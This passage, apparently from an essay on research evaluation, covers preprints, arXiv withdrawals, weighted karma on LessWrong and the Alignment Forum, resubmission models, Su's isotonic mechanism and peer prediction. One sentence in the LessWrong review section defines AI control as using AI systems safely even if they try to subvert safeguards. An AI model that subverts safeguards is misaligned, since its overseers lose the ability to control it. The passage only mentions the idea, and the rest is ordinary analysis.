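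So a post can bring a paper many readers but few citations. The trial doesn't rule out a larger effect in machine learning, where the two accounts have a much bigger share of the field's attention and papers age faster. But much of the gap Weissburg and colleagues found likely comes from which papers the accounts choose to share. An account like AK's could test this by taking half of the papers it planned to share and deciding at random whether to post each one. A year of posts would show how much of the gap comes from the posts themselves.

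Recommendation sites have a related problem. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, runs a daily page of papers that users vote on, and other sites suggest papers similar to those someone has already read. When a paper gets noticed on the first day, people who would never have found it otherwise then read it and vote for it. These sites also show authors' names and institutions, and the WSDM trial suggests that these influence even reviewers asked to judge the work itself.

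### Preprints and double-blind review

A preprint that names its authors also weakens double-blind review, because a reviewer can find it with one search. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues anonymously surveyed reviewers at ICML 2021 and at the economics and computation conference EC 2021. More than a third said they had searched online for a paper assigned to them. Some were probably looking for related work or checking for plagiarism, but a search for the title will show the authors either way.

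Rastogi and colleagues also measured how often reviewers come across preprints without looking for them. At ICML, this happened in about 11% of pairings between a reviewer and a relevant preprint when the preprint came from a top-ten institution, and 7% otherwise. At EC, the figures were 22% and 18%. Papers from top-ten institutions therefore lose their anonymity slightly more often, but deliberate searching seems to reveal more identities than chance encounters do, at least at ICML.

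No conference has randomised early posting to test whether it helps a paper get accepted, so Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2023) used records of ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022. Comparing acceptance rates alone would be misleading, because authors may be quicker to post their stronger papers. Adjusting for topic and authors helps, but nobody can measure a paper's quality directly.

Elazar and colleagues used later citations to separate the effect of early posting from that of paper quality. Better papers get more citations, so if early posting does not itself affect citations in the long run, any citation advantage of early-posted papers must reflect their quality. The researchers used that advantage to estimate how much quality had inflated the difference in acceptance, and corrected for it. After the correction, early posting had at most a small effect on acceptance, and this effect did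 not differ significantly between well-cited and little-cited authors, or between higher- and lower-ranked institutions.

The assumption about citations is the weak point. An early preprint has more time to find readers, and if it gains citations that way, the method attributes them to quality and subtracts too much from the estimated effect on acceptance. The true effect could then be larger than the estimate.

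The lack of any special benefit for famous authors is also less reassuring than it looks, because a study of this kind could easily miss a small effect. In the WSDM trial, seeing a famous author's name raised a typical paper's chance of a favourable recommendation by about seven percentage points. If a third of reviewers learn the names from a preprint, the average chance would rise by only about two percentage points. This rough calculation suggests that early posting does limited damage to double-blind review as long as most reviewers don't look for the preprint.

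Banning early preprints would stop them from revealing authors' identities to reviewers, but authors would have to keep their results to themselves for three months, or much longer if the first conference rejected the paper. A student would have nothing public to show in the meantime. Asking reviewers not to search, as NeurIPS does, has none of these drawbacks, though the 2021 surveys suggest that many would search anyway.

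### Why authors withdraw preprints

A paper becomes part of the permanent record once arXiv announces it. Authors can withdraw a paper, but the earlier versions stay available. arXiv removes a paper completely only if the submitter had no legal right to post it. It may also withdraw a paper that breaks its rules, or add a note of concern to the listing.

Delip Rao and colleagues (2024), including Dietterich, collected all the withdrawals they could find up to September 2024 in a dataset called WithdrarXiv. It contains just over 14,000 papers from more than three decades. arXiv now holds nearly 3 million manuscripts and held somewhat fewer then, so authors withdraw roughly one paper in 200.

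Rao and colleagues sorted the withdrawn papers into ten groups according to the comments that authors left. The reasons range from critical errors, such as a proof that fails, to breaches of arXiv's policies. Authors also withdraw papers that contain no mistakes, for example to merge them into longer ones. Because authors write the comments themselves, someone who has found an embarrassing error may describe it vaguely.

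A withdrawal rate of one in 200 is far below the rate of potentially substantive mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues' checker found in published machine learning papers. Even if many of those were false alarms, most papers with such mistakes are still up. Part of the gap is harmless, because authors who find an error can upload a corrected version, which doesn't count as a withdrawal and is easier than getting a conference to amend its proceedings. But only the authors can do this, and arXiv isn't obliged to show a reader's critique to later readers.

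## Weighted votes on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

On a forum, a critique can appear directly below the post it criticises, and readers can vote on both. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, an experienced user's vote can count ten times as much as a newcomer's. A post's karma matches to some extent what LessWrong's readers think of it a year or more later. Nobody seems to have tested whether karma matches experts' judgement.

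### Why alignment researchers use forums

The Alignment Forum opened in October 2018 as the successor to the Agent Foundations Forum, according to the EA Forum's page *AI Alignment Forum*. By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts. The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, and it took its voting system from LessWrong.

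The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* explains why its founders preferred a forum to a journal or conference. Alignment was a young field without agreed methods, and they wanted researchers to share ideas quickly. A forum publishes immediately, anyone can link to a post, and readers provide a "distributed rating of quality". The FAQ equates this rating with peer review, although readers can vote without reading past the first paragraph. Forums also suit conceptual work, which arXiv may now reject as a position paper.

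### How a post reaches readers

Moderators check a new user's first post or comment before it appears. They also classify each LessWrong post as a frontpage post or a personal blogpost. Frontpage posts must be broadly relevant to the site's interests, not tied to recent events, and written to explain rather than persuade. The home page's list of recent posts leaves out personal blogposts by default, so even a good argument about this month's AI policy may start with a smaller audience.

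The list of recent posts balances karma against age. LessWrong says it uses the formula of Hacker News, a technology news site, which is usually given as

(*p* − 1) / (*t* + 2)ᴳ

where *p* is the number of points, *t* is the post's age in hours, and *G* sets how fast posts sink. If *G* were 1.2, for example, a day-old post would need about nine times as many points as a two-hour-old post to rank beside it.

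Moderators also pick about three posts a week as "curated" and email them to subscribers. The list had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically over half of them opened the email.

LessWrong has also experimented with software that recommends posts people are likely to click on. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* reports that the software kept showing the most clickbait-like posts. The developer made it rotate its recommendations and take half of them from posts more than a year old, though the age rule reduced clicks.

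### How much each vote counts

Users can cast a normal vote or a strong one. A normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. LessWrong's *Vote Strength* gives the scale for strong votes:

| Voter's karma | Strong vote | Voter's karma | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
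| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

One strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma equals ten ordinary votes from newcomers. If eight newcomers upvote a comment and that user strongly downvotes it, the votes add up to −2. Vote strength rises much more slowly than karma, so going from 1,000 to 25,000 karma adds only four points to a strong vote.

### Who belongs to the Alignment Forum

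Members of the Alignment Forum can post there without review and promote other people's work from LessWrong. Their votes also count towards a separate Alignment Forum karma score. The forum had only 50 to 100 members in about August 2021. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to join, and the forum usually invites someone only after several members are excited about that person's work.

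Anyone else can submit a post, which appears on LessWrong immediately. The team promises to decide within three days whether to admit it to the Alignment Forum, and to give at least a one-sentence explanation if it declines.

The process for joining the Alignment Forum has caused frustration. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student who studies how machine learning models work internally describes applying twice in 2020 and never hearing back. The student published from a co-author's account instead and could not reply to comments on the forum. The team replied that the co-author had contacted a moderator who did not want to decide alone, and that the request had bypassed the normal process. An administrator later said in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum?* that for a time nobody had been actively promoting posts or adding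 members.

Keeping membership small spares experts from reading weak posts, and a commenter on the forum's FAQ accepts that this will miss some good ones. But when the people who run the filter are busy, an author who hears nothing can't tell whether they rejected the work or never looked at it.

### Rules on AI-written posts

LessWrong tightened its rules on LLM use in early 2026. Authors must put text in a labelled block if an LLM wrote or substantially edited it, even if a person revised it afterwards. They may use an LLM for light editing or research without a label. The site automatically rejects posts that score too high on a detector for LLM-written text, not counting the labelled blocks. These automatic rejections now apply to established users as well as new ones. A new user's post is unlikely to be approved if it is mostly labelled LLM text.

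LessWrong allows AI agents to post only if a human puts serious effort into the text and vouches for it. It makes an exception for an agent that has little-known information and good reason to think that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

Some respected authors objected. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, dictates his drafts, has an LLM turn them into prose and then edits the result. He worried that he would have had to label several of his widely read posts. Moderators replied that those posts were fine and that the detector had scored them zero. Another author defended the same method while two thirds of the way through a long series, but later reported on LessWrong that the cleaned-up transcripts had turned out to be "basically useless" and that he was rewriting everything by hand. This is only one case, but it supports the moderators' view that authors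 often misjudge text an LLM has helped them write.

Since 3 July 2026, the EA Forum has run every post through the AI-text detector Pangram and labelled it by how much AI writing it seems to contain, so that readers can decide for themselves (Tremlett and Francis, 2026, *EA Forum LLM-use policy*). Tremlett and Francis considered relying on karma alone to filter LLM-written posts, but many of these look worth reading until someone has spent time on them and found few ideas. LessWrong has had the same problem, and one of its moderators has seen poor posts that were clearly written by LLMs reach about 20 karma.

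### What an upvote means

LessWrong's FAQ says that an upvote should mean "I want to see more of this" and a downvote the opposite. Some users instead vote to move the total towards the score they think a post deserves. A reader who likes a post with 50 points but thinks it deserves about 30 would upvote it under the FAQ's rule, but downvote it or not vote under the other.

People who vote based on a post's current total argue that, because karma affects how long a post stays on the home page, it is reasonable to stop upvoting once the post has had enough attention. Otherwise a mildly amusing joke could end up above a careful argument. Critics say this loses information about how many people found a post valuable. If half the readers thought a post was superb and the other half got nothing from it, the second group might vote it down towards zero. Since some people vote based on the total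 and others don't, two posts with the same total may have had very different receptions.

Voters can also confuse quality with agreement. In 2022 LessWrong added a separate agreement vote to comments, which does not affect karma. Readers can now upvote a careful comment and still show that they think its conclusion is wrong. LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* gives an example from the site's yearly review of old posts. Users disagreed with Zack Davis more than with any other reviewer, but the organiser who wrote up the results says that at least one of his reviews influenced the organiser's own vote, which few reviews did. People can still upvote whatever they agree with, but the second vote gives them a separate way to express agreement.

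### The dispute over weighting

The main argument for weighting votes is that it protects a site's standards when many newcomers arrive at once. One user in a discussion of vote strength on LessWrong recalls this as part of the original reason. With equal votes, a post that attracts a crowd from elsewhere can rank far above the work that regular readers value. Weighting also makes it harder to cheat with fake accounts, since each new account adds only one point. A contributor to the EA Forum discussion *Vote power should scale with karma* says weighting helps keep moderation manageable there because users push bad posts out of sight themselves.

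Critics think weighted voting gives a few people too much power. One says that two or three heavy downvotes can bury a reasonable comment deep in a thread, where few others vote. *Eliminate or Adjust Strong Upvotes to Improve the Forum* proposes abolishing strong votes or halving their strength. The most active users are likely to share the community's usual opinions, so giving their votes extra weight may make it harder for dissenting posts to find readers. In that case, weighting would make karma a more consistent but less valid measure of quality.

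A user's karma is the sum of votes on everything she has written, so it also rewards volume. A user who earns two points on each of 500 comments has 1,000 karma and a strong vote worth 6, while a user who earns 200 points on one excellent post has a strong vote worth 3.

Post scores also inflate as regular users gain karma. If 20 people with 1,000 karma each strongly upvote a post, it gains 120 points. Once they all have 25,000 karma, the same votes add 200. Readership has grown too, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise in scores comes from heavier votes. A commenter on *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* suggests dividing the number of upvotes by the number of people who viewed a post, which would help correct for both vote weight and readership.

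In practice, the effect of weighted voting depends heavily on how sparingly users cast their powerful votes. Several users who have such votes say they rarely cast them on comments. One reports strongly voting on no more than 1–2% of comments, but often doing so during community controversies. If others behave the same way, a few people's influence is greatest when opinion is most divided.

Little evidence exists on how much weighting changes the results. In the second yearly review, LessWrong's team compared the votes of users with at least 1,000 karma to everyone's votes and found no major differences among the top posts. Who votes can matter more than how their votes are weighted. In the review of posts from 2020, a tool for estimating the risk of catching covid won by a wide margin, but among Alignment Forum members, a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive was well ahead.

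### Early votes

LessWrong automatically gives each post a strong upvote from its author, and the weight of that vote depends on the author's karma. A newcomer's post starts with 1 point, while a post by someone with 25,000 karma starts with 10. If readers follow earlier votes, the higher starting score could attract more upvotes.

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested whether early votes influence later ones in a randomised trial on a social news site, published in 2013. Of 101,281 new comments, the researchers gave a random few an immediate upvote, gave others a downvote and left the rest alone. The first person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had the artificial upvote, and these comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. The artificial downvotes had no lasting effect because other readers offset them with extra upvotes. The herding appeared in discussions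 of topics such as politics and business, but not economics or IT.

LessWrong also displays karma, so some herding is likely there, but the 25% figure can't be applied to it because the trial covered short comments and single points. Readers of a technical post may rely more on their own judgement, for which the IT result is weak evidence, or they may rely more on the score because the post is hard to judge. Karma also brings a LessWrong post more readers, so early upvotes could help it both by influencing later voters and by increasing their number. Unfair downvotes may be corrected less often on posts than they were in the trial, since a post downvoted early has few later readers who could upvote it.

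An informal experiment on LessWrong varied the first comment below each post and seemed to find a fairly large effect on karma. But the data did not fit the assumptions of the statistical test, so the effect may not be real. LessWrong could get better evidence by hiding karma for two days on a random half of new posts.

### Voting again a year later

LessWrong also asks users to vote again on old posts every year. *Are we full of bullshit?*, which announced the review of 2024 posts, says that most of the site's questions can't be settled by a simple experiment. Readers therefore need another way to check whether posts that once excited them still make sense.

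Users first nominate posts by voting for them. Posts with at least two positive votes go into a month of discussion, when anyone can write a review, and those with at least one review go to a final vote. Unlike ordinary karma votes, these votes use up points. A vote of strength 1 takes 1 point, strength 4 takes 10 and strength 9 takes 45, which fits the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Each voter has 500 points, enough for 11 votes of strength 9 or 50 of strength 4. If someone uses more, the system scales down all of that person's votes.

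LessWrong then multiplies each vote by the voter's strong-vote power, so votes from people with high karma count for more here as well. Until the 2023 review, users with at least 1,000 karma got three times the weight, according to LessWrong. Users nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts from 2024, and 196 received at least one review and a positive total. Only 363 people voted, and the top 50 posts, about 1% of the year's posts, went into the site's "Best of" collection.

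The review may discourage criticism, because even a hostile review qualifies a previously unreviewed post for the final vote. Another objection is that the process looks for the best posts and has no stage for finding popular ones that turned out to be wrong. A participant in the same discussion replied that anyone can find these by looking for posts with high karma and poor review results.

If a critical review of a winning post earns at least 10 karma, LessWrong shows it wherever it features the post. arXiv doesn't offer critics anything similar. When a post on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to subvert safeguards, did well in the previous review, readers who skimmed the list of winners also saw John Wentworth's objection to it.

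### Karma compared with other judgements

One reader compared the karma of posts from 2018 with the votes they received in the first review, using its published results. The correlation was 0.355, or 0.425 without one post that users had heavily downvoted because of its author. Karma therefore accounted for only about 13% to 18% of the variation in review votes.

This figure understates the link across all posts, because only posts that had passed nomination were in the final vote. But other things push it up, since many of the same people vote both times, they can see a post's karma, and they are more likely to have read the popular posts. The comparison mostly shows how far a community's first opinion agrees with its second, and neither opinion is a check on whether a post was correct.

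*What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?* compares the karma of ten prize-winning EA Forum posts with one evaluator's estimates of their impact. With ten posts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the comparison could detect only a very strong relationship.

No one seems to have published a comparison of karma with citations or expert ratings for alignment posts. Two specialists could each rate a few hundred Alignment Forum posts for correctness and importance, without seeing the karma or the author's name. Their ratings would show how well karma tracks expert opinion and how often the two specialists agree.

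### Why expert review stayed small

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to add expert review to the Alignment Forum by writing detailed reviews of its posts, but they published only a few. A careful review of a long post can take days, and the few people able to write one usually have their own research to do. Conferences can require authors to review other submissions, but a forum has already published its authors' posts, so it has little to offer them for reviewing or to withhold if they don't.

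The yearly review has lasted longer because participating takes less work. Most participants only vote, and reviews can be short. LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports 227 reviews and 168 posts in the final vote, or about 1.4 reviews per post, compared with an average of 3.8 per paper at ICML 2026. Forum reviewers also choose what to review, so a difficult post may get only a friend's recommendation or nothing. A new journal, *Alignment*, is trying to organise expert review outside the forums.

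Without such reviews, karma measures how much a post appeals to the people who read and vote on it, which favours subjects on which everyone has an opinion. Lizka and Ben, who worked on the EA Forum, concluded that karma there overrates posts about the community, and considered moving them to a separate section. Karma underrates a long post with a new theorem, because perhaps five readers could check the proof and none of them is required to.

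Such a post can still do well if its introduction is clear and its author is well known. Strong upvotes from ten people with 25,000 karma each could bring it to 100 karma. Readers can hover over the score to see how many people voted, but they can't find out whether any of the ten checked the proof.

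## Models of resubmission, effort and truthful scoring

Nobody has to check the proof in a forum post. Conferences require people to review papers, but a reviewer gains little by checking a proof, and an author loses little by sending a rejected paper to the next conference. Researchers have modelled these incentives to work out what would follow from particular assumptions. They can use the results to expose a bad argument or suggest a rule worth testing, but they need data to find out whether authors and reviewers behave as assumed.

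### Resubmitting until a committee says yes

When one committee in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time. If a rejected paper had that chance with every new committee, it would have a 48% chance (1 − 0.851⁴) of getting in within four more tries.

The 48% figure overstates the chance for weak papers, because 14.9% is an average and a weak paper takes the same weaknesses to each committee. Suppose that 30% of rejected papers are borderline, with a 40% chance at each try, and the other 70% are weak, with a 4% chance. The average chance is still about 15%, but after four tries 87% of the borderline papers and 15% of the weak ones have been accepted, or 37% overall. These numbers are invented, but any mixture of stronger and weaker papers with the same average would bring the total below 48%.

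Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, model an author's decision to keep trying. The author can submit to a prestigious conference or settle for a venue that accepts everything, such as arXiv. Settling now is worth 1 and acceptance at the conference is worth *V*. Each round of delay multiplies either value by *η*, a number below 1. If the conference accepts the paper with probability *P*, trying once and then settling is worth *PV* + (1 − *P*)*η*. This is better than settling now if

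*P* > (1 − *η*) / (*V* − *η*)

If acceptance is worth twice as much as settling, and each round of delay reduces the payoff by 10%, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9%. The author in this model already knows how good her paper is, so she learns nothing from a rejection and resubmits until she succeeds. A paper just above the cut-off needs about 11 submissions on average. At ICML's 3.8 reviews per submission, that is about 42 reviews.

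Every submitted paper therefore gets in eventually, even if committees reject most papers in any one round. Zhang and colleagues call this the resubmission paradox. To keep out papers below a certain quality, the conference has to require a higher score than a paper of that quality deserves. With one review per paper and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the acceptance threshold in this example must be 1.3 points above the standard the conference wants. Doubling the noise doubles this gap, and a good paper, one point above the desired standard, would then need five submissions on average instead of 2.7.

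In the model, lowering the acceptance bar doesn't stop papers from coming back, contrary to a common suggestion. Authors start submitting papers they would previously have held back, and these become the new borderline papers that are resubmitted repeatedly. Limiting the number of tries saves some reviews but doesn't change which papers authors submit, because the cut-off for submitting is the same when only one try is allowed. In simulations based on ICLR data, asking for more than three reviews per paper rarely improved the balance between quality and workload, while better reviews often did.

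The model covers only how noisy reviews increase workload by causing resubmissions. The reverse effect, in which the extra work makes reviews worse, would complete the vicious circle that people often describe. Zhang and colleagues mention this effect in their introduction but do not model it, and the two NeurIPS experiments give it no clear support.

The model's weakest assumption is that authors know how good their papers are, which Zhang and colleagues themselves call "somewhat unrealistic". The NeurIPS 2021 survey found that authors were far too optimistic about their chances, and overconfident authors will submit papers that authors in the model would keep back. In further simulations, where authors had only a rough idea of how good their papers were and learned from reviews, the balance between quality and workload was much worse. Real authors also revise their papers, and some give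 up.

A newer simulation, *Science Utopia?* (2026), uses LLM agents as researchers. By the tenth simulated year, conferences were receiving 2.78 submissions for every new paper, or 2.59 if the number of researchers grew. When acceptance was stricter, papers were rejected more times in a row. This effect is in the same direction as in the simpler model, but its size depends on how the agents behave. Conferences could measure the real ratio by matching submissions to earlier ones on OpenReview.

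Submission caps may do little about this. Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews? Stop Asking Nicely and Start Incentivizing with a Credit System*, argues that the volume comes from many authors who lose nothing by submitting unready or repeatedly rejected work. ICLR has set a limit of 20 papers per author for 2027, but at ICLR 2025 fewer than 50 people were authors on more than 20 papers, and nobody was first author on more than seven. Zhong also suspects that people over a limit would take their names off some papers and let their co-authors submit them.

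### Why compulsory reviewing doesn't produce careful reviews

A careful review takes the reviewer's time, but the benefits go mostly to the authors and readers. Zhong argues that people who review only because they have to will therefore do the minimum that keeps their own papers safe.

For example, suppose that a careful review takes six hours and a superficial one takes one, and that losing a paper to a desk rejection is as bad for the reviewer as losing 200 hours of work. If she cares only about her own interests, she will spend the extra five hours only if they lower her chance of that punishment by at least 2.5 percentage points.

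The real chance seems to be much smaller. In 2025 NeurIPS had about 20,500 reviewers and rejected only 11 papers because of negligent reviewing. Even if only a tenth of the reviewers were careless and they accounted for all 11 cases, a careless reviewer had about a 0.5% risk of a rejection. She saved five hours, and her expected loss was about one hour.

Organisers can't simply punish more people, because a bad review is harder to prove than a missing one. A request for more experiments could be thoughtful, or it could be something the reviewer writes about every paper. To find out, somebody has to read the paper carefully, which means doing the review again. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, rejected 19 otherwise acceptable papers in 2025 over irresponsible reviewing. According to Zhong, most of these cases involved reviewers who had abandoned the job completely.

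Compulsory reviewing therefore produces more reviews, since organisers can count them, but gives nobody a reason to write better ones. It may lower their average quality by bringing in people who would have declined with good reason, such as authors who contributed only one specialised part of a paper and can't judge a typical submission. AAAI told its 2026 reviewers to "do your best" with papers outside their field. Since July 2025, ACL Rolling Review has let otherwise qualified authors ask for an exemption if they lack the expertise.

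Rewarding reviewers raises the same verification problem, because organisers have to recognise good reviews before they can reward them. Agarwal and colleagues announced that ICML 2026 would offer free registration to the top 25% of reviewers, but in the NeurIPS 2022 trial people rated padded reviews above the originals. Credit and payment schemes also depend on solving this problem.

The weakest premise is that reviewers care only about themselves. The ICLR 2025 feedback trial suggests that many want to do a decent job, since some voluntarily revised their reviews after an LLM commented on them. Zhong does not measure whether compulsory reviewers do worse than volunteers. Organisers could test this by planting flaws in a few papers and comparing how many each group catches.

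### The isotonic mechanism

An author usually knows her papers better than a reviewer does, but if a conference asked her to score them, she would have every reason to exaggerate. Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed asking only for a ranking in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021). His isotonic mechanism then changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible to make them fit the ranking. If *y* is a paper's raw score and *r* its adjusted score, it picks the adjusted scores that minimise

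Σ(*y* − *r*)²

while never giving a paper a lower score than one the author ranked below it.

Suppose papers A, B and C have raw scores of 5, 7 and 3, and their author ranks them A, B, C. A's adjusted score must then be at least as high as B's. Moving both to their average meets this requirement with the smallest total of squared changes, so the adjusted scores are 6, 6 and 3. That total is 2, whereas raising A to 7 and leaving B alone would make it 4. The adjusted scores always have the same sum as the raw ones, so an author can't use a ranking to raise all her papers' scores at once.

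Su proves that honesty is the author's best strategy under three assumptions. The author knows the true order of her papers, the noise in the scores follows the same pattern for all of them, and her total benefit is the sum of a convex function of each paper's score, so an extra point is worth at least as much to her on a high score as on a low one.

An example with two papers shows why the last assumption matters. If the papers deserve and receive scores of 8 and 4, an honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, while a false one changes both to 6, moving two points from the better paper to the worse one. The author loses from this change if points are worth more at the top of the scale. Su defends the assumption by pointing out that a very high score can bring a talk or an award, which does far more for a paper than a poster.

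His longer paper, *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism* (2022), shows that a ranking is also the most detailed information a conference can be sure of getting honestly in this way. A question such as "how good is your best paper?" would give some authors a reason to lie. In *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review*, Yan, Su and Fan (2023) show that honesty is also the best strategy with a coarser ranking, in which an author sorts her papers into groups and might only single out her best one. But she could still put all her papers in one group, which would give the conference no information, so they suggest that organisers could require a minimum number of groups.

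But many authors mainly want as many acceptances as possible, so an extra point matters a lot to them when a paper is just below the bar and not at all when it is above. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su, 2023) describes how such an author could cheat. For example, she might have one paper with a score of 9 and three with scores of 5, at a conference that accepts papers scoring at least 6. If she ranks them honestly, only the first gets in. If she ranks her best paper last, the mechanism changes all four scores to their average, 6, and all four get in.

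Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su propose reviewing an author's papers in the order she ranks them. In the simplest version, the conference reviews each later paper only if it accepted the one before. Ranking a weak paper first could leave the others unreviewed, so it is in her interest to rank truthfully as long as she wants more and better papers accepted. The method also discourages authors from submitting weak extra papers. In simulations with ICLR data, it required about 20% fewer reviews without lowering the quality of the accepted papers.

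The simplest version would be harsh at a real conference, where one unlucky rejection could cause all of an author's other submissions to be rejected too. The researchers therefore also describe gentler rules, such as continuing to the next paper with a probability that depends on the last paper's score. A conference could avoid delays by reviewing all the papers at once and making only the decisions in sequence, but this would not reduce the number of reviews.

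### ICML's experiments with rankings

In 2023 ICML asked authors to rank their submissions and promised not to use the answers. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the 1,342 rankings received, which covered 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions. Nobody knows a paper's true score, so the researchers picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted its score using the rankings, and checked how well the result predicted the average score of the paper's other reviews. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error from 2.57 to about 2.0, or by 19% to 23% depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

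This is good evidence that adjusted scores are more reliable, meaning closer to what a larger group of reviewers would give. It doesn't show that they are better at identifying correct papers. The benefit in practice would probably be smaller, since conferences average three or four scores, which already removes some of the noise.

Part of the improvement may also come from averaging rather than from what authors know. If two equally good papers get a 4 and a 6, moving both to 5 makes the scores more accurate whichever one the author prefers. Repeating the calculation with shuffled rankings would show how much of the improvement comes from averaging alone. The authors' rankings do contain some information, because when the researchers reversed a random 20% of them, the number of the conference's 81 oral papers among the 81 papers with the highest adjusted scores fell from 32 to 26. But the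 raw scores alone had identified 31.

Reviewers gave the papers that authors ranked highest an average score of 4.80 out of 10, only slightly above the 4.50 for those ranked lowest. For 42% of authors, the lowest-ranked paper scored at least as well as the highest-ranked one. Authors anticipated this fairly well, estimating its probability at 37% on average.

Su and Su report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that papers ranked highest by their authors had twice as many citations after 16 months as those ranked lowest. Of the 22 papers with over 150 citations, 17 were ranked highest. The pattern remained when they compared papers with similar review scores. Some of the difference could come from promotion, however, because authors may give more talks and write more posts about the papers they like best.

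The 2023 experiment can't show whether authors would be honest when something depended on the answer. Only 59% said they would probably give the same ranking if ICML used it for decisions. A supervisor might favour the paper of a student who is about to look for a job. Co-authors also disagree about which paper is better, so the assumption that authors know the true order is only partly right. When two co-authors had ranked the same pair, they contradicted each other 31% of the time if the papers' review scores were within a point and 26% if they were further apart.

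After two more trials in 2024 and 2025, ICML put rankings to use in 2026. Authors with several submissions could rank them just after the deadline, before any reviews existed. The conference then calculated adjusted scores and sorted papers into a few groups by how far the adjusted score was from the raw one. ACs saw a paper's group but not whether its adjusted score was higher or lower than its raw score. In the example with papers A, B and C, both A and B have a difference of 1, so an AC would not know that the author thinks A is underrated and B overrated. The AC could ask for another review or look again at the existing ones.

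This removes most of the reward for cheating. Nobody accepts papers based on the adjusted scores, so an author who ranks her outstanding paper last no longer helps her other papers get accepted. She also draws extra scrutiny to her best work. But Su's theorem doesn't cover this use either, since it assumes that authors benefit from the adjusted scores. ICML also averages the results from different co-authors' rankings, which Su and colleagues acknowledge does not generally guarantee honesty even when authors do benefit from the scores.

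*An Isotonic Mechanism for Overlapping Ownership* (2023) analyses a version of the mechanism for joint papers. Honest ranking by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no author gains by ranking dishonestly if all the others rank honestly. Other equilibria may exist, but none is better for any author.

Rankings also help some authors more than others. In 2023, the adjustment reduced the error by 15% for authors with two submissions and by 54% for the two authors who ranked 17 papers each. A person with one submission can't rank anything, although 77% of papers had at least one author with several. Critics worry that people might submit filler papers to lengthen their rankings. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, answer that splitting long lists by topic makes the gains more even, and that the adjusted scores only direct attention and don't decide acceptance. They were running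 a randomised experiment on the effect of ranking length at ICML 2026 and expected to report results later that year. Two of them were also the conference's integrity chairs, so an independent analysis would be welcome.

The mechanism may suit awards better than acceptance decisions, because a best paper award is worth far more than a slightly higher score on a poster, which is close to what the theorem assumes. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes using it to recommend award winners. Six papers won outstanding paper awards at ICML 2023. Three of them came from authors who had ranked their own submissions, and in each case the winning paper was ranked first.

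### Peer prediction

Reviewers also need a reason to be honest and careful. If the truth about a paper came out later, a conference could pay the reviewers who had been right. Peer prediction is a way to pay reviewers when the truth never comes out. It compares each reviewer's report with another reviewer's report on the same paper, and pays more if one helps to predict the other.

Paying reviewers simply for agreeing would be a mistake. Suppose that reviewers favour a quarter of all papers, and that two reviewers' verdicts have a correlation of 0.29, the figure implied by Arbuzov and colleagues' analysis for NeurIPS 2014. Two honest reviewers then agree 73% of the time. If both always say "reject", they agree 100% of the time without reading the paper. This is also an equilibrium, because a reviewer who reads the papers while everyone else says "reject" only loses money.

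One solution is to subtract the agreement expected by chance. Honest reviewers in the example would agree 62.5% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated, so they are paid only for the remaining 11 points. Reviewers who always say "reject" would agree 100% of the time by chance and earn nothing. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) proves a similar result for a more sophisticated payment rule, under which reviewers who make no effort earn zero on average and everyone does better when all reviewers report real information. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adjusts the payments so that the truthful equilibrium pays more than any other. Equilibria with uninformative reports still exist, but reviewers have less reason to settle on one.

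These proofs assume that a reviewer who makes no effort learns nothing about what the others will say, which was more plausible before LLMs. Two reviewers who paste a paper into similar chatbots will produce reports that match each other and vary from paper to paper, so the payment rule would treat them as informative. In Baumann and colleagues' study, AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other. With that correlation, the two chatbot users would agree 18 percentage points more often than chance and earn more than the two honest reviewers. At a conference that shows authors' names, reviewers could also match each other's reports without effort by relying on the authors' fame.

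Peer prediction can reward reviewers for agreeing with each other, but it can't distinguish agreement about the quality of the proof from agreement about the polish of the writing. To reward reviewers for judging correctness, a conference would need at least some papers whose correctness it already knew, such as ones with planted flaws.

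## Prediction markets, staking, credits and paid review

In a prediction market, people bet on whether a paper is right, and a conference can use the odds as a filter. Unlike in peer prediction, someone must eventually find out whether the paper was right. Under other proposals, readers stake money on the work they recommend, or reviewers earn credits or cash. Prediction markets have the best evidence, though it comes from the social and behavioural sciences, while support for the other schemes is mostly argument.

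### Betting on whether a finding holds up

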